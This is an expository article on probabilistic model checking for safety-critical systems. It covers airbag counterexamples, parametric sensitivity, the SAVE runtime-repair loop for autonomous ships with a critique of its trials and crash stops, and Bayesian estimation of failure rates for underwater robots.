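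In an early industrial use, a German group working with the car supplier TRW Automotive modelled an airbag controller in PRISM (Aljazzar, Fischer and colleagues, 2009, *Safety Analysis of an Airbag System using Probabilistic FMEA*). They were mainly concerned that the airbag might go off without a crash, which could make the driver lose control. In one version of the system, a single microcontroller reads two acceleration sensors and decides whether there has been a crash. If so, it sends commands to two protective components: a transistor that switches on the power and a firing chip that ignites the charge.

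Aljazzar and colleagues allowed the microcontroller, the transistor and the firing chip all to fail, and set a limit of about one unintended firing in 100 million hours of driving. The system met the limit for a one-hour drive but exceeded it for five- and ten-hour drives. Although the firing chip was the least reliable component, a counterexample showed that microcontroller failures contributed most of the probability of an unintended firing. This makes sense because a faulty microcontroller can command both protective components at once, while a faulty firing chip usually can't ignite anything as long as the transistor keeps the power off. A better firing chip would therefore have helped little. Adding a second microcontroller, as TRW did, brought the system within the limit.

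The counterexample also showed that runs in which several components failed added very little to the total, so the engineers could leave them out of later models. But finding a counterexample takes a separate search, because probabilistic model checking doesn't produce one as a by-product (*High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, 2013). The airbag search took about 50 minutes on a model with 6,618 states.

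The result can also be too long to read. In *QuantUM* (2011), a later analysis of an airbag controller, the counterexample had 738 paths. The software condensed them to five in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure.

The number of paths grows even faster in a chain of situations, because the ship can return to earlier situations before it fails. From Clear, the invented ship fails within 50 steps with probability 0.0493, which exceeds the limit of 0.04. The most probable failing path, which goes straight to Close and then to failure, has probability 0.001. An engineer who adds up the path probabilities, starting with the largest, needs more than 10,000 paths to exceed 0.04. All of them end with the transition from Close to failure, which is the only thing the engineer needs to learn from them.

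A critical subsystem explains a violation without listing paths. It is a part of the chain, preferably a small one, that breaks the limit even if every run that leaves it counts as safe. With 18 situations, there are only 2¹⁷ = 131,072 ways to choose a part that includes a given starting situation, so a program could try them all. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, use optimisation to find the smallest such parts in larger models. They note that the field has no agreed form for these explanations and uses both paths and subsystems.

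Neither form would help much with SAVE's limits. For example, a chain might have 18 situations, with every step carrying a 10% risk of f2 and the other 90% divided equally among the situations. Against a failure limit of 0.04, the explanation is a single path in which the ship fails at the first step, with probability 0.10. A limit of 0.95 is so loose that the explanation must cover almost every way the ship can fail. The counterexample must include nearly every way of failing in the first 29 steps, or about 10³⁵ paths. The smallest critical subsystem is the whole chain, since leaving out even one situation excludes so many runs that the probability of failure drops to 0.67 or less.

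### Replacing numbers with symbols

In parametric model checking, the modeller replaces some of the transition probabilities with symbols, and the program computes how the result depends on them.

For the invented ship, let q be the probability of moving from Clear to Close and r the probability of failing from Close. They were 0.05 and 0.02. The three ways of failing within three steps from Clear now have probabilities q × r, (1 − q) × q × r and 0.08 × q × r, which add up to

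f₃ = q × r × (2.08 − q).

With the original numbers this gives 0.00203, as before. The formula for 50 steps is much longer, but a computer can solve it for the limit in the same way. To lower the probability of failure when starting in Clear from 0.0493 to 0.04, the engineer can reduce r from 0.02 to about 0.016 by improving how the ship behaves when another vessel is near, or reduce q from 0.05 to just under 0.04 by choosing routes that keep it further from other traffic. The engineer couldn't get either of these figures from the score of 0.0093 alone.

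If there are too many symbols for a formula, the program can still compute how fast the result changes with each one (the partial derivative). Reducing r by 0.001 lowers the ship's probability of failure over 50 steps by about 0.0024, while the same reduction in q lowers it by about 0.0009. But q is larger to begin with, so cutting either one by a fifth has nearly the same effect, and the engineer still has to consider which is easier to reduce.

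*Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ground vehicle that delivers a package across five types of terrain. On each type, the vehicle may slip and fail to move. With rough estimates of the slip probabilities, the model predicts a journey of 25.51 steps, while the true figure is 21.62. The derivative of the predicted journey length with respect to slip probability is largest for the fourth terrain, at 22.96, so an error of 0.01 in that probability shifts the prediction by about 0.23 steps. The derivative is zero for the third terrain because the planned route never crosses it.

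Testers would gain more from another sample on the first terrain, where they have only 12, than on the fourth, where they already have 60. Badings and colleagues compute that one more sample would tighten the upper bound on the journey time by 2.74 steps for the first terrain and 0.07 for the fourth. Likewise, the transition that matters most to the ship's safety may not be the one that most needs further testing.

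With 18 situations and two failures, the ship's table has 18 rows of 20 entries. Each row must add up to 1, so 342 of the 360 entries are free to vary. That is too many for the methods that compute exactly which parameter values meet a requirement. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) reports that these methods rarely handle more than dozens of parameters. To use them, an engineer would have to fix most of the table and treat only a few suspect entries as parameters.

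Derivatives are much easier to compute. Badings and colleagues computed them for models with over a million states and thousands of parameters. Gall and colleagues estimate them from simulated runs instead of solving equations for the whole chain. With 100,000 runs, their estimates pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the true derivatives. Simulation is unnecessary for the ship because its table is small and its horizon is only 50 steps. A program can compute the exact derivatives alongside the failure probabilities, one round at a time.

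The ship has two failure limits, and a change that helps with one may not help with the other. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for checking several requirements at once. It runs a model checker on a sample of parameter values, fits a simple curve to the results for each requirement, and marks the regions where a violation is possible. These regions may overlap. On the ship, for example, a high probability of meeting dense traffic might break both limits, so one test with that setting would reveal both problems. Chi and colleagues also calculate how many random tests are enough to find most of the violated requirements. The number depends on which parameter values the tester considers likely.

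### How the computation grows

Checking the chains takes the most computation of any part of SAVE, so Vázquez and colleagues timed it for increasing numbers of situations. They report running times in the range of seconds, which they consider promising for use at sea. They also write that as the number of situations increases, the number of states grows linearly and the number of transitions grows exponentially.

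The second statement is wrong. In a fully connected chain, each of the n situations has a transition to every situation, including itself, and to both failures. Each failure has one transition, back to itself. The total number of transitions is n(n + 2) + 2, which grows with the square of n.

| Situations | Transitions if fully connected |
|---|---|
| 18 | 362 |
| 36 | 1,370 |
| 72 | 5,330 |
| 1,024 | 1,050,626 |

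Doubling the number of situations roughly quadruples the number of transitions. If growth were exponential, with each added situation doubling the number of transitions, going from 18 situations to 36 would multiply it by more than 260,000. Vázquez and colleagues rightly call full connection the worst case. A real ship would probably have far fewer transitions, since traffic seldom jumps from no vessels to a high density of both types in one step.

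The number of situations grows exponentially as engineers add features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 situations, and 20 give more than a million, with about 10¹² transitions in the worst case. Testers would run out of time to fill in the table long before the computation became impossible.

Checking the ship as it stands takes little arithmetic. Fifty rounds with 360 probabilities take 18,000 multiplications for each failure, which a laptop does in well under a millisecond. If the whole check takes seconds, most of that time presumably goes into starting PRISM and loading the models.

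Using a separate chain for each starting situation also adds work that the scores don't require. The weighted-sum rule gives the probability of failure from every situation at once, just as it gave the figures for Clear and Close together. With 1,024 fully connected situations, this calculation takes about 50 million multiplications, whereas repeating it for each starting situation takes about 50 billion. Separate chains are useful only if the software changes one without changing the others.

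Checking also takes longer when the requirement covers a longer period, because it needs more rounds. Aljazzar and colleagues checked the largest airbag model, which had 615,600 states, in 311 seconds against a requirement that covered a few hundredths of a second. The same model took more than 12 hours to check against a requirement that covered a ten-hour drive. Checking a ten-hour ship voyage, with an observation every second, would take 36,000 rounds instead of 50. With 18 situations, that is still only about 13 million multiplications per failure.

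Model checking is used on far bigger models in other fields. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used chains with more than 10¹⁰ states, which were regular enough to store in compressed form. Programs that can check such large models are complicated, and Baier and colleagues note that users have found bugs in them. They suggest having the program also produce a certificate, which a separate program can use to confirm the result. For a chain of 18 situations, an engineer can get much the same assurance by repeating the calculation in a spreadsheet.

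## The same ship when a bound is violated

Checking 18 situations takes so little computation that it can be repeated throughout a voyage. Tests in port cover only the traffic that the testers thought of. If the vessels in some strait turn out to be much faster than those tested, the ship may fail more often in situations that had met their limits. Vázquez and colleagues therefore keep the model checker running at sea. When a situation breaks a limit, the software changes the chain so that a ship entering that situation goes no further. They equate this with a crash stop on the real ship, which means running the engines full astern to stop as quickly as possible.

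### The repair loop

During the voyage, the software repeats these steps:

1. It works out the current situation from the sensors, which must detect nearby vessels, tell type A from type B and estimate the time to collision. It also logs any failure.
2. It updates the transition probabilities from these observations and rebuilds the chains.
3. It checks the chain that starts from the current situation. If this chain meets both limits, the ship carries on as before.
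4. Otherwise, it scores every situation and picks the one with the highest criticality score.
5. It deletes all transitions out of that situation and puts in a single transition back to it, with probability 1. The situation is now a sink state.
6. It rescores the other situations, because closing one changes the results for the rest. If any of them still breaks a limit, it returns to step 4. It gives up when it reaches a maximum number of closures, which was four in the trials.

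The invented ship from the first section needs only one pass through the loop. Suppose that in port its risk of failing from Close was 0.01 per step, and its probability of returning to Clear was 0.91. Its success probability over 50 steps is then 0.975 from Clear and 0.965 from Close, both above the 0.96 minimum. At sea the traffic is faster, and the updates raise the risk to 0.02 and lower the probability of returning to Clear to 0.90, the numbers used earlier. The ship is in Clear at the time, and its success probability from there drops to 0.951, which is 0.009 below the minimum. The shortfall from Close is larger, at 0.029, so the software closes that situation. In the new chain, a ship in Clear either stays there or enters Close, and a ship in Close stays there permanently. The ship can't reach the failure state from either situation, so its success probability is 1 from both and the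 loop ends.

Computer scientists call this kind of change model repair. *Model Repair Revamped*, a 2021 paper, describes the original problem as taking a chain that violates its requirement and finding one that meets it by changing only the transition probabilities. The paper then searches a family of chains that count as admissible repairs. SAVE needs little searching because it always makes the same change, but that change is admissible only if the ship can actually stop.

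Vázquez and colleagues also describe the closure as blocking access to the situation, and their results list closed situations as "avoided". But deleting the transitions out of Close leaves the transition into it, so other vessels still come near the ship and the ship then stops. To keep the ship out of Close altogether, the controller would have to take another route or slow down early, and testers would have to find out which situations the ship met instead, some of which might be worse.

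If engineers tested several controllers before the voyage, the software can also switch to one that breaks no limit. It chooses the controller least likely to take the ship outside its operational design domain, and picks at random if several are equally good. Switching has better evidence than closing because testers have watched the other controller sail, but the reported trials include only closures.

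### Why closing a situation never raises the computed risk

The repair of the invented ship worked perfectly, and it would have worked for any ship, because the probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end in failure. *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction* (2019) calls these paths "danger paths".

Suppose the software closes a situation c. Danger paths that never enter c keep the same probability, because the software does not change their transitions. Danger paths that enter c now have probability 0, because they must leave c to reach the failure state and the probability of leaving is 0. The only new transition leads from c back to c, so it adds no danger paths. The computed probability of failure therefore goes down, or stays the same if no danger path within the horizon went through c.

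The argument holds for any starting situation, any horizon and any table of probabilities, including a wrong one. It holds even when the software closes a harmless situation. If the software closed Clear instead of Close, the invented ship would stop whenever nothing was near it. The probability of success would be 1 from Clear and about 0.978 from Close, so this absurd repair would also meet the 0.96 minimum.

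In the model, a stopped ship counts as safe because the requirement is only that the ship stay out of the failure state for 50 steps, and a ship in any other sink state stays out of it forever.

The same argument shows that closing a situation can never raise the probability of reaching port. In the ferry version of the invented ship, which moves from Clear to Arrived with probability 0.01 per step, the probability of arriving from Clear was about 0.90. When the situation Close is closed, the ferry either arrives or stops for good, and it arrives with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.05), or about 0.17. The ship's two limits concern only failures, but an engineer who added a minimum probability of arrival to the requirements would see this drop immediately.

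### Twenty trials

Vázquez and colleagues tried the loop on 20 variants of the ship model. For each one, they set the vessels' positions and speeds at random to produce different situations and transition probabilities. They then added random disturbances to the transition matrix, to represent conditions outside the operational design domain, such as faster vessels. The baseline was a ship with a fixed controller. It broke at least one limit in every variant, while the loop brought 14 of the 20 within both limits. They print the results for ten:

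| Variant | Limits broken | Worst score | Repaired | Situations closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f2 | 0.03890 | yes | s2, s3 |
| 2 | f1 and f2 | 0.03482 | yes | s2, s3, s5 |
| 3 | f1 and f2 | 0.03556 | yes | s3, s4 |
| 4 | f1 and f2 | 0.04483 | yes | s5, s1, s3, s2 |
| 5 | f1 and f2 | 0.04905 | no | – |
| 16 | f2 | 0.04994 | yes | s1 |
| 17 | f2 | 0.04999 | yes | s3, s4 |
| 18 | f1 | 0.00998 | yes | s3 |
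| 19 | f1 and f2 | 0.04999 | no | – |
| 20 | f1 and f2 | 0.04999 | no | – |

The loop was almost certain to do better than the baseline. Every trial starts from a variant that breaks a limit, so a ship that changes nothing scores zero out of 20, while closing situations can only lower the computed probabilities. Without the maximum of four closures, the loop would have repaired all 20, because a chain with every situation closed never fails. The 14 variants it repaired are those that needed four closures or fewer.

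Vázquez and colleagues point out that every variant the loop couldn't repair had a score above 0.04. But the loop did repair three of the six printed variants above 0.04 (4, 16 and 17), and variant 17 has the same score to five decimal places as the unrepaired 19 and 20. The number of limits broken separates the results equally well. The loop repaired all four variants that broke one limit and three of the six that broke both. Neither pattern is strong, because three failures distributed at random among the ten variants would all land in a given group of six one time in six.

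The score is a poor guide to the number of closures because it measures how bad the worst situation is, whereas the number of closures depends on how many bad situations there are and how they connect. After a closure, another situation still breaks the f2 limit only if a ship starting there has a near-collision in at least 95% of runs without first entering a closed situation. A ship might be almost certain to have a near-collision from s1 and still need only one closure, as in variant 16, because the other situations are harmless or because a ship starting in them often passes through s1 before a near-collision. Five bad situations would make the loop fail if the ship never moved from one to another, even if each missed the limit by very little.

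Because the f2 limit is so loose, a repaired ship also need not be much safer, even in the model.

All 15 closures in the last column of the table involve situations s1 to s5. That would be an unlikely coincidence in a grid of 18, unless the numbering puts the most dangerous situations first. The trials may have used only about five situations. In that case, the repaired ship in variant 4 could sail in only one of them.

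The trials used random positions and speeds, disturbances and model checking to produce and analyse tables of probabilities. The crash stop appears in them only as a sink state. No simulated ship ran its engines astern, and none had to keep clear of a ship that did. The 14 repairs therefore show that the software can find a set of closures that satisfies the model checker. This is a useful test of the software, but it does not estimate how many collisions a ship would avoid.

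### How reliable the stop has to be

When Close is closed, the invented ship has a success probability of 1, but over 50 steps starting from Clear, it spends an average of about 32 steps stopped. It enters Close with probability 0.05 at each step, so it stops within the 50 steps in 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, of runs.

If the stop fails with probability q and a failed stop ends in a collision, the probability of failure within 50 steps is about 0.92 × q. The 0.96 minimum allows a failure probability of 0.04, so q must be below about 0.043. A ship that is already in Close when the software closes that situation has to stop immediately, so q can be at most 0.04.

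A stop that fails one time in 25 (q = 0.04) is nearly twice as dangerous as continuing through the same encounter under the ship's own controller. Each time the ship enters Close under that controller, it eventually either returns to Clear or fails, and it fails with probability 0.02/(0.90 + 0.02), or about 0.022. The stop still passes the check because the stopped ship has only one encounter, while the moving ship typically has two or three in 50 steps.

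A real ship will eventually start again. If it returns to Clear one step after each successful stop, and stops again at the next encounter, q must be below about 0.017 for the ship to meet the same minimum. Even if every stop succeeds, another vessel could hit the ship after it has stopped. The table gives the largest risk that the 0.96 minimum allows under each assumption for a ship that starts in Clear.

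| What can go wrong | Largest risk allowed |
|---|---|
| The stop fails; after a successful stop, the ship is safe until step 50 | 4.3% per stop |
| The stop fails; after a successful stop, the ship restarts and may have to stop again | 1.7% per stop |
| The stop always works, but another vessel may hit the stopped ship | 0.13% per step |

The 0.13% is small because the ship stays stopped for so long, but with one-minute steps it still allows one collision in about every 13 hours stopped.

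### What a stop involves at sea

A 200-metre cargo ship that goes full astern from near full speed may travel two or three kilometres before it stops. On many ships the rudder has little effect while the propeller runs backwards, so the crew can't rely on braking and turning at once. In SAVE, the stop begins when the ship enters a closed situation. If that situation has a short time to collision, the ship may already have too little room to stop. Vázquez and colleagues don't state how many seconds or minutes count as short, so nobody can compare that time with the ship's stopping time.

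Engine trouble alone probably wouldn't push q above 0.043. Washington Department of Ecology's *Focus on* (2018), a review of propulsion failures, reports 49 losses of propulsion in about 7,267 ship entries into the state's waters in 2016, or about one in 150. Some were only partial losses, and the chance that an engine fails just when the ship needs to stop should be much lower than that. However, many large ships must stop the main engine and restart it in reverse to go astern, and starting trouble is fairly common. It accounted for 10 of the 138 incidents from 2012 to 2017 in which the department could identify the affected system. Distance and the behaviour of other vessels are likely to contribute more to q than machinery does.

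Whether stopping helps depends on where the ship is. In *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2024) describe for the European Maritime Safety Agency a way to assess autonomous ships. They warn that whether cutting power to the thrusters leads to a safe state depends heavily on the operation and its phase. They list drifting with idling thrusters as an example of a temporary state, in which the operator ashore typically has to act within a short time.

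For each fallback state, Kvinnesland and colleagues require the analyst to record the parts of the voyage where it applies, the systems that must be working, and limits such as sea state or whether the ship can anchor. SAVE's sink state records none of this, so it doesn't distinguish a stop in open water from a stop in a narrow channel if the ship has the same number of neighbours and the same time to collision in both. Their method also requires any second safety measure to cope with the original danger as if the first had done nothing. For the ship, that means a plan for when the engines don't respond and the other vessel is still approaching. The chain has no such plan, because nothing can follow a sink state.

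In road engineering, a minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle enters when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that this is not a safe state if the remaining risk exceeds the accepted threshold. That risk can also change while the vehicle is stopped. *Automated vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a car on the hard shoulder, which may become unsafe as the traffic changes and should then leave as soon as possible. The operator may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable place and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

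Cars can stop within metres, but their stops have still caused trouble. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of such incidents. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the travel lanes of San Francisco's North Beach, blocking the narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the roadway near a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. A problem like the one in North Beach could arise in a busy strait if several ships ran the same software and shared their data, because one change in the traffic could close the same situation for all of them.

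Stopping is also not the obvious emergency manoeuvre at sea. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) describes an emergency controller that keeps the ship moving in all three of its responses. The ship normally steers behind the other vessel's stern. If the other vessel is coming almost straight at it, the ship first turns by 90 degrees, and if the other vessel is approaching from behind and is still far enough away, the ship speeds up. The researchers could not verify that this controller minimises collision risk. Similar work on cars and aircraft relies on states that remain safe indefinitely, but the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, don't specify the characteristics of such a state. SAVE avoids the problem by treating every closed situation as indefinitely safe.

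A ship could also choose its response to suit the scene. When an alarm goes off, the software in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) uses a camera image to pick one of several short manoeuvres. Each candidate path must stay in the water and keep a minimum safety margin, and a human operator can override the choice. Adding this choice to the ship's model would turn the Markov chain into a Markov decision process.

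### The warning and the planned simulator

By step 4 of the loop, the software has found that the current situation breaks a limit and has ranked all the others, possibly well before a failure. Vázquez and colleagues illustrate this with a vessel that unexpectedly slows down. At time t₁ the software predicts a collision within the next 50 steps. Under the fixed controller, which gives no warning, the collision happens at t₂. SAVE adapts the controller at t₁ and avoids the collision. They give no values for t₁ or t₂, so the length of the warning is unknown.

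The warning also specifies the situation, such as many type-A vessels and a short time to collision, and the limit that the ship is likely to break there. An engineer can trace it back through the transition probabilities to the test data and the operational design domain, which could help a designer decide which part of the controller to improve. Vázquez and colleagues see this traceability as missing from earlier methods that check a system while it runs.

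An operator warned early has gentler options than a crash stop, such as reducing speed or waiting outside the strait. A person could also catch a false alarm. The University of York's *boundaries of autonomy*, an earlier project on autonomous ships, studied how operators ashore can detect hazardous deviations from a ship's planned path in time to act. The project started from the problem that a ship designed to deviate when it detects danger may do so because of wrong information or a fault, which can itself lead to a collision. An unnecessary crash stop in dense traffic would be an example.

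Vázquez and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They plan to use an end-to-end ship simulation from an industrial partner, implement safety mechanisms that include a crash stop, and test the loop with different control strategies. With a simulator, they could order thousands of stops in each situation and measure how often the ship stops in time, how often another vessel hits it afterwards and how long it takes to get under way again. These measurements would replace the transition with probability 1 from a closed situation back to itself, and closing a situation could then raise the computed risk as well as lower it. If stops by the invented ship failed 6% of the time, closing the situation Close would raise the ship's probability of failure from 0.049 to 0.055, which would be a reason to keep the ship moving.

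## Underwater robots and probabilities learned from few missions

An underwater robot that cleans the mooring chains of a wind farm may attempt each job only once, whereas a simulator can repeat a crash stop thousands of times. The robot's owners also need to know the probability of failures they hope never to see. Since 2018, a group from Heriot-Watt, York and other universities has worked on checking Markov models when there are too few data to estimate the transition probabilities precisely. The group ran its robots only in simulation. Researchers from Oxford and Southampton used similar planning tools on a vehicle in real water, but their trial tested something else.

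### What a hundred observations can settle

The invented ship fails from Close with probability 0.02 per step. Suppose testers estimated this from two failures in 100 observations of Close. The standard 95% interval for the true probability then runs from about 0.002 to 0.070. Testers would see two or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time if the true probability were 0.070, and two or more about as rarely if it were 0.002.

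We put each end of this interval into the table and adjust the probability of returning to Clear so that the row still adds up to 1. The probability of success over 50 steps from Clear is then 0.994 at best and 0.836 at worst. The required 0.96 lies between them, so the check is undecided. A model checker given only the 0.02 would return 0.951 and report a violation.

| Observations of Close | Failures | 95% interval for the risk | Success over 50 steps from Clear |
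|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.002 to 0.070 | 0.836 to 0.994 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.012 to 0.031 | 0.925 to 0.969 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.0163 to 0.0243 | 0.940 to 0.9596 |

Testers need about 5,000 observations to show, by a narrow margin, that this ship breaks the requirement. The ship spends about one step in 20 in Close, so collecting them would take some 67 days of sailing with one-minute steps. Testers could identify a much worse ship sooner, but this one is hard to judge because its risk of 0.02 is close to 0.016, the highest the requirement allows.

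An interval Markov chain applies the same idea to the whole table. Each transition probability is a range, such as 0.92 to 0.95, and the model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of success that the ranges allow. If the lowest meets the minimum, the requirement holds for every chain within the ranges. If only the highest meets it, the testers need more data. The result tends to be cautious because the checker computes the lowest value with many probabilities at the worst ends of their ranges. A 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues lists such uncertain models among the field's main recent extensions.

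A success probability of 0.96 over 50 steps allows a constant failure risk of about 0.000816 per step. At that risk, the chance of seeing no failure in n steps is (1 − 0.000816)ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about n = 3,670. Testers therefore need about 3,670 situation changes without a failure to support the requirement at 95% confidence. If they see one failure, they need about 5,800.

This calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, independently of the others. On the ship, the risk surely differs between the 17 situations that can occur. If testers make a separate claim at 95% confidence for each situation, the chance that all 17 claims are right may be only about 42%. To be 95% confident in all 17 together, they would need about 7,110 failure-free steps in each situation, or 121,000 in total. The steps may well not be independent either, since consecutive steps often belong to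 the same encounter.

### Adding what the engineers already believe

Engineers rarely start from nothing. For a Bayesian estimate, they state a prior, which is their belief before the test. In the simplest version, the prior counts as a number of imaginary observations. If the engineers guess that the risk from Close is 0.01, and trust the guess as much as 100 observations, it counts as one failure in 100. Adding the two real failures in 100 gives three in 200, or 0.015. In general, the estimate is

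(n₀ × p₀ + failures) / (n₀ + observations),

where p₀ is the guess and n₀ is its weight.

If the engineers give their guess the weight of 100 observations, the estimated risk is 0.015, the ship's success probability from Clear is 0.963, and it passes. If they give it the weight of only ten, the estimate is 0.019, the success probability is 0.953, and the ship fails. The guess and the test results are the same in both cases, and choosing a weight of 100 over a weight of 10 seems hard to defend.

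*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) presents an estimator that lets engineers give one range for their prior guess at a probability and another for the weight of that guess. It then computes the lowest and highest estimates that any combination of values from those ranges can produce. This method uses sets of priors and suits events that happen often enough to be counted.

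The example is an underwater robot that searches for a valve panel and turns the valves. Its model is an ordinary discrete-time Markov chain with six states in three layers. The top layer holds normal work, such as searching. The middle layer holds unsafe states, such as low visibility in muddy water, from which the robot can either return to normal work or fail. The bottom layer holds the failures, including catastrophic ones. Engineers can take the top layer from the software that plans the mission and the other two from an ordinary safety analysis.

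In 49 simulated missions, the robot made 1,566 transitions from the searching state at one of its two speeds, and 85 of them ended with the panel found. The prior range for the probability of finding the panel on such a transition was 0.01 to 0.1, with a weight between 100 and 300. The lowest estimate is therefore (300 × 0.01 + 85)/(300 + 1,566), or 0.047, and the highest is (300 × 0.1 + 85)/(300 + 1,566), or 0.062. The true value in the simulation was 0.05.

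### Estimating a catastrophe nobody has seen

Estimating the probability of catastrophic failures requires a different estimator, because simply counting past failures would put it at zero. Zhao and colleagues point out that engineers normally redesign a robot after such a failure, which makes the old data obsolete, so the record of the current design contains no catastrophic failures.

The experts in their example supply only one number, a 90% confidence that the robot cannot fail catastrophically from the unsafe state at all. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The estimator, which they call conservative Bayesian inference, finds the prior that leads to the highest estimate. After n transitions from the unsafe state without a catastrophe, and with confidence θ that none is possible, the estimate is at most

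(1 − θ)/θ × 1/(n + 1) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ.

The last factor is close to 0.37 for large n. The robot's estimate was 0.000032, which corresponds to about 1,280 transitions. The true value in the simulation was 0.00001, so the method overestimated it by a factor of about three, which is the safe direction for an error.

The estimate is conservative only if one accepts the experts' 90% confidence that a catastrophe is impossible, though. Without any prior, 1,280 transitions and no failures give a 95% upper limit of about 0.0023, about 70 times the estimate. An upper limit should be higher than an average, but not by this much. If the experts were only 50% confident, (1 − θ)/θ would be 1 instead of 1/9, so the estimate would be nine times higher, and the computed risk of a catastrophe per mission would rise almost as much. Reviewers of such a result should check where the 90% came from before they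 examine the model.

From these estimates, Zhao and colleagues computed a probability between 0.857 and 0.961 that the robot would complete its next mission, and between 0.0008 and 0.0016 that it would fail catastrophically. Even 49 missions would be too few to tell whether the robot met a required completion probability of 0.96, because that value lies within the first range.

They generated the missions with PRISM's simulator, using probabilities based on information from PANDORA, a European project on underwater robots, although their abstract describes the data as coming from a real-world deployment. Because the missions were simulated, readers can compare the estimates with the true values. Six of the seven intervals contain the true value. The seventh runs from 0.0014 to 0.0032 for a transition whose true probability was 0.001. This interval is consistent with a prior whose range reached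 up to 0.01 and two occurrences in about 1,280 transitions, where the average would be 1.3. The slightly high count and the pessimistic prior were enough to push the whole interval above the true value. The overestimate was harmless if the event was a bad one, but an optimistic prior could produce an underestimate in the same way.

### A robot that decides whether to try again

In a later study by the same group, *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023), a robot inspects six mooring chains that hold floating wind turbines in place, and cleans them with a water jet if marine growth hides the metal. The paper models the mission as a continuous-time Markov chain. Each transition has a rate, which is the average number of times it would happen per unit of time if it could keep happening. If the rates out of a state add up to R,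 the robot leaves the state within time t with probability 1 − e^(−Rt). The probability that it leaves by a particular transition is that transition's rate divided by R.

Suppose a cleaning attempt succeeds at a rate of 0.5 per minute and fails at a rate of 0.1 per minute. It ends within five minutes with probability 1 − e^(−3), or about 0.95, and it eventually succeeds with probability 5/6. Because the model uses rates, it has no time step whose length must be stated. Unstated step lengths were a recurring problem with the warehouse vehicle and the ship. The model is still memoryless, so an attempt that has lasted ten minutes has the same expected time remaining as one that has just begun.

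A cleaning attempt can end in a clean mooring chain, failure, or catastrophic damage to the robot or the chain. The robot must keep the probability of such damage during the mission to at most 5%, written `P≤0.05 [ F damage ]`. It must also have enough energy to finish. Among the plans that meet both requirements, it chooses one that cleans the most chains. Earlier trials provide the rates for travel, inspection and preparation, so the robot has to learn only the rates of the three outcomes.

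Failed attempts are regular events, so the method estimates their rate using a set of priors, with observation time in place of the number of observations. The prior rate is about 0.0163 to 0.0179 per unit of time, and the prior has the same weight as 10 to 20 time units of observation. If the robot fails once in its first ten time units, the estimated rate rises to about 0.044 to 0.059, roughly triple the prior rate, because the prior is weak.

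Successful cleaning and catastrophic damage count as one-off events, for which the experts give a partial prior. For damage, they are about 88% sure that the rate is below roughly 10⁻⁸ and 10% sure that it lies between that and roughly 10⁻⁷, which leaves 2% for higher rates. For cleaning, they put 10% on rates below about 0.12, 85% on rates between 0.12 and about 0.9, and 5% on higher rates. The estimator considers every full prior that fits these percentages and computes the lowest and highest estimates. Unlike the 2018 version, it gives a lower limit as well as an upper one, which matters for events engineers want to happen, such as successful cleaning.

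The 2% affects the upper limit more than the 98% does. After t units of time without damage, the least favourable prior puts the 2% at a rate of about 1/t, which is high enough to be worrying but low enough that the absence of damage is unsurprising. The formula for the upper limit then gives about 0.0084/t. After 10,000 time units without damage, the limit is still about 8 × 10⁻⁷, or 80 times the rate that the experts consider most likely to be an overestimate.

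Something similar happens at the lower end for cleaning. The 10% of prior probability below a rate of 0.12 may lie at zero, which would mean that the job is impossible, and each unsuccessful minute makes this more likely. A robot that keeps trying an impossible job will continue until it is damaged, so failed attempts raise the computed risk of damage even though no damage has occurred. If the damage rate were 10⁻⁷ and the cleaning rate 0.12, the probability of damage before success would be less than one in a million. This is far below the 5% limit, which matters only because the priors allow for worse rates.

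### From ranges of rates to a decision

Before each attempt, a version of PRISM turns the ranges of rates into ranges for the probability of damage and for the energy needed. A plan is acceptable only if its entire range meets the requirements. In the simulated mission that Zhao and colleagues describe, eight plans included cleaning the third mooring chain:

- Before the first attempt, all eight were acceptable, and the robot took the one that cleaned the most. The attempt failed.
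- Before the second, seven remained. Three tied for the most mooring chains cleaned, and the robot picked one of them at random. It failed again.
- Before the third, five remained, and this time the cleaning succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues also report a case in which the lower end of the success probability stayed above 0.95 for the robot's first three attempts at a mooring chain. By the fourth, it had dropped below that level and no acceptable plan was left, so the robot moved on to the next chain.

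Skipping a mooring chain lowers the computed risk because the robot does less, which resembles closing a situation on the ship. But the robot can actually skip a chain, and the model includes the drawback, since the robot tries to clean as many chains as it can. Zhao and colleagues also mention a consequence outside the model, which is that a second robot or people must carry out another mission to deal with what the first robot left behind.

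They say that their estimates for one-off events are robust, meaning that the true rate lies within the computed limits. Their proof shows only that the limits contain the average estimate from every prior that fits the experts' percentages. The true rate can lie outside the limits if the experts are wrong or the data happen to be unusual. The 95% interval from plain counting is often much wider, but it has a known frequency of error and needs no experts. Model checking correctly carries either kind of range through to the results for the mission, but an engineer can't use it to decide which kind to believe.

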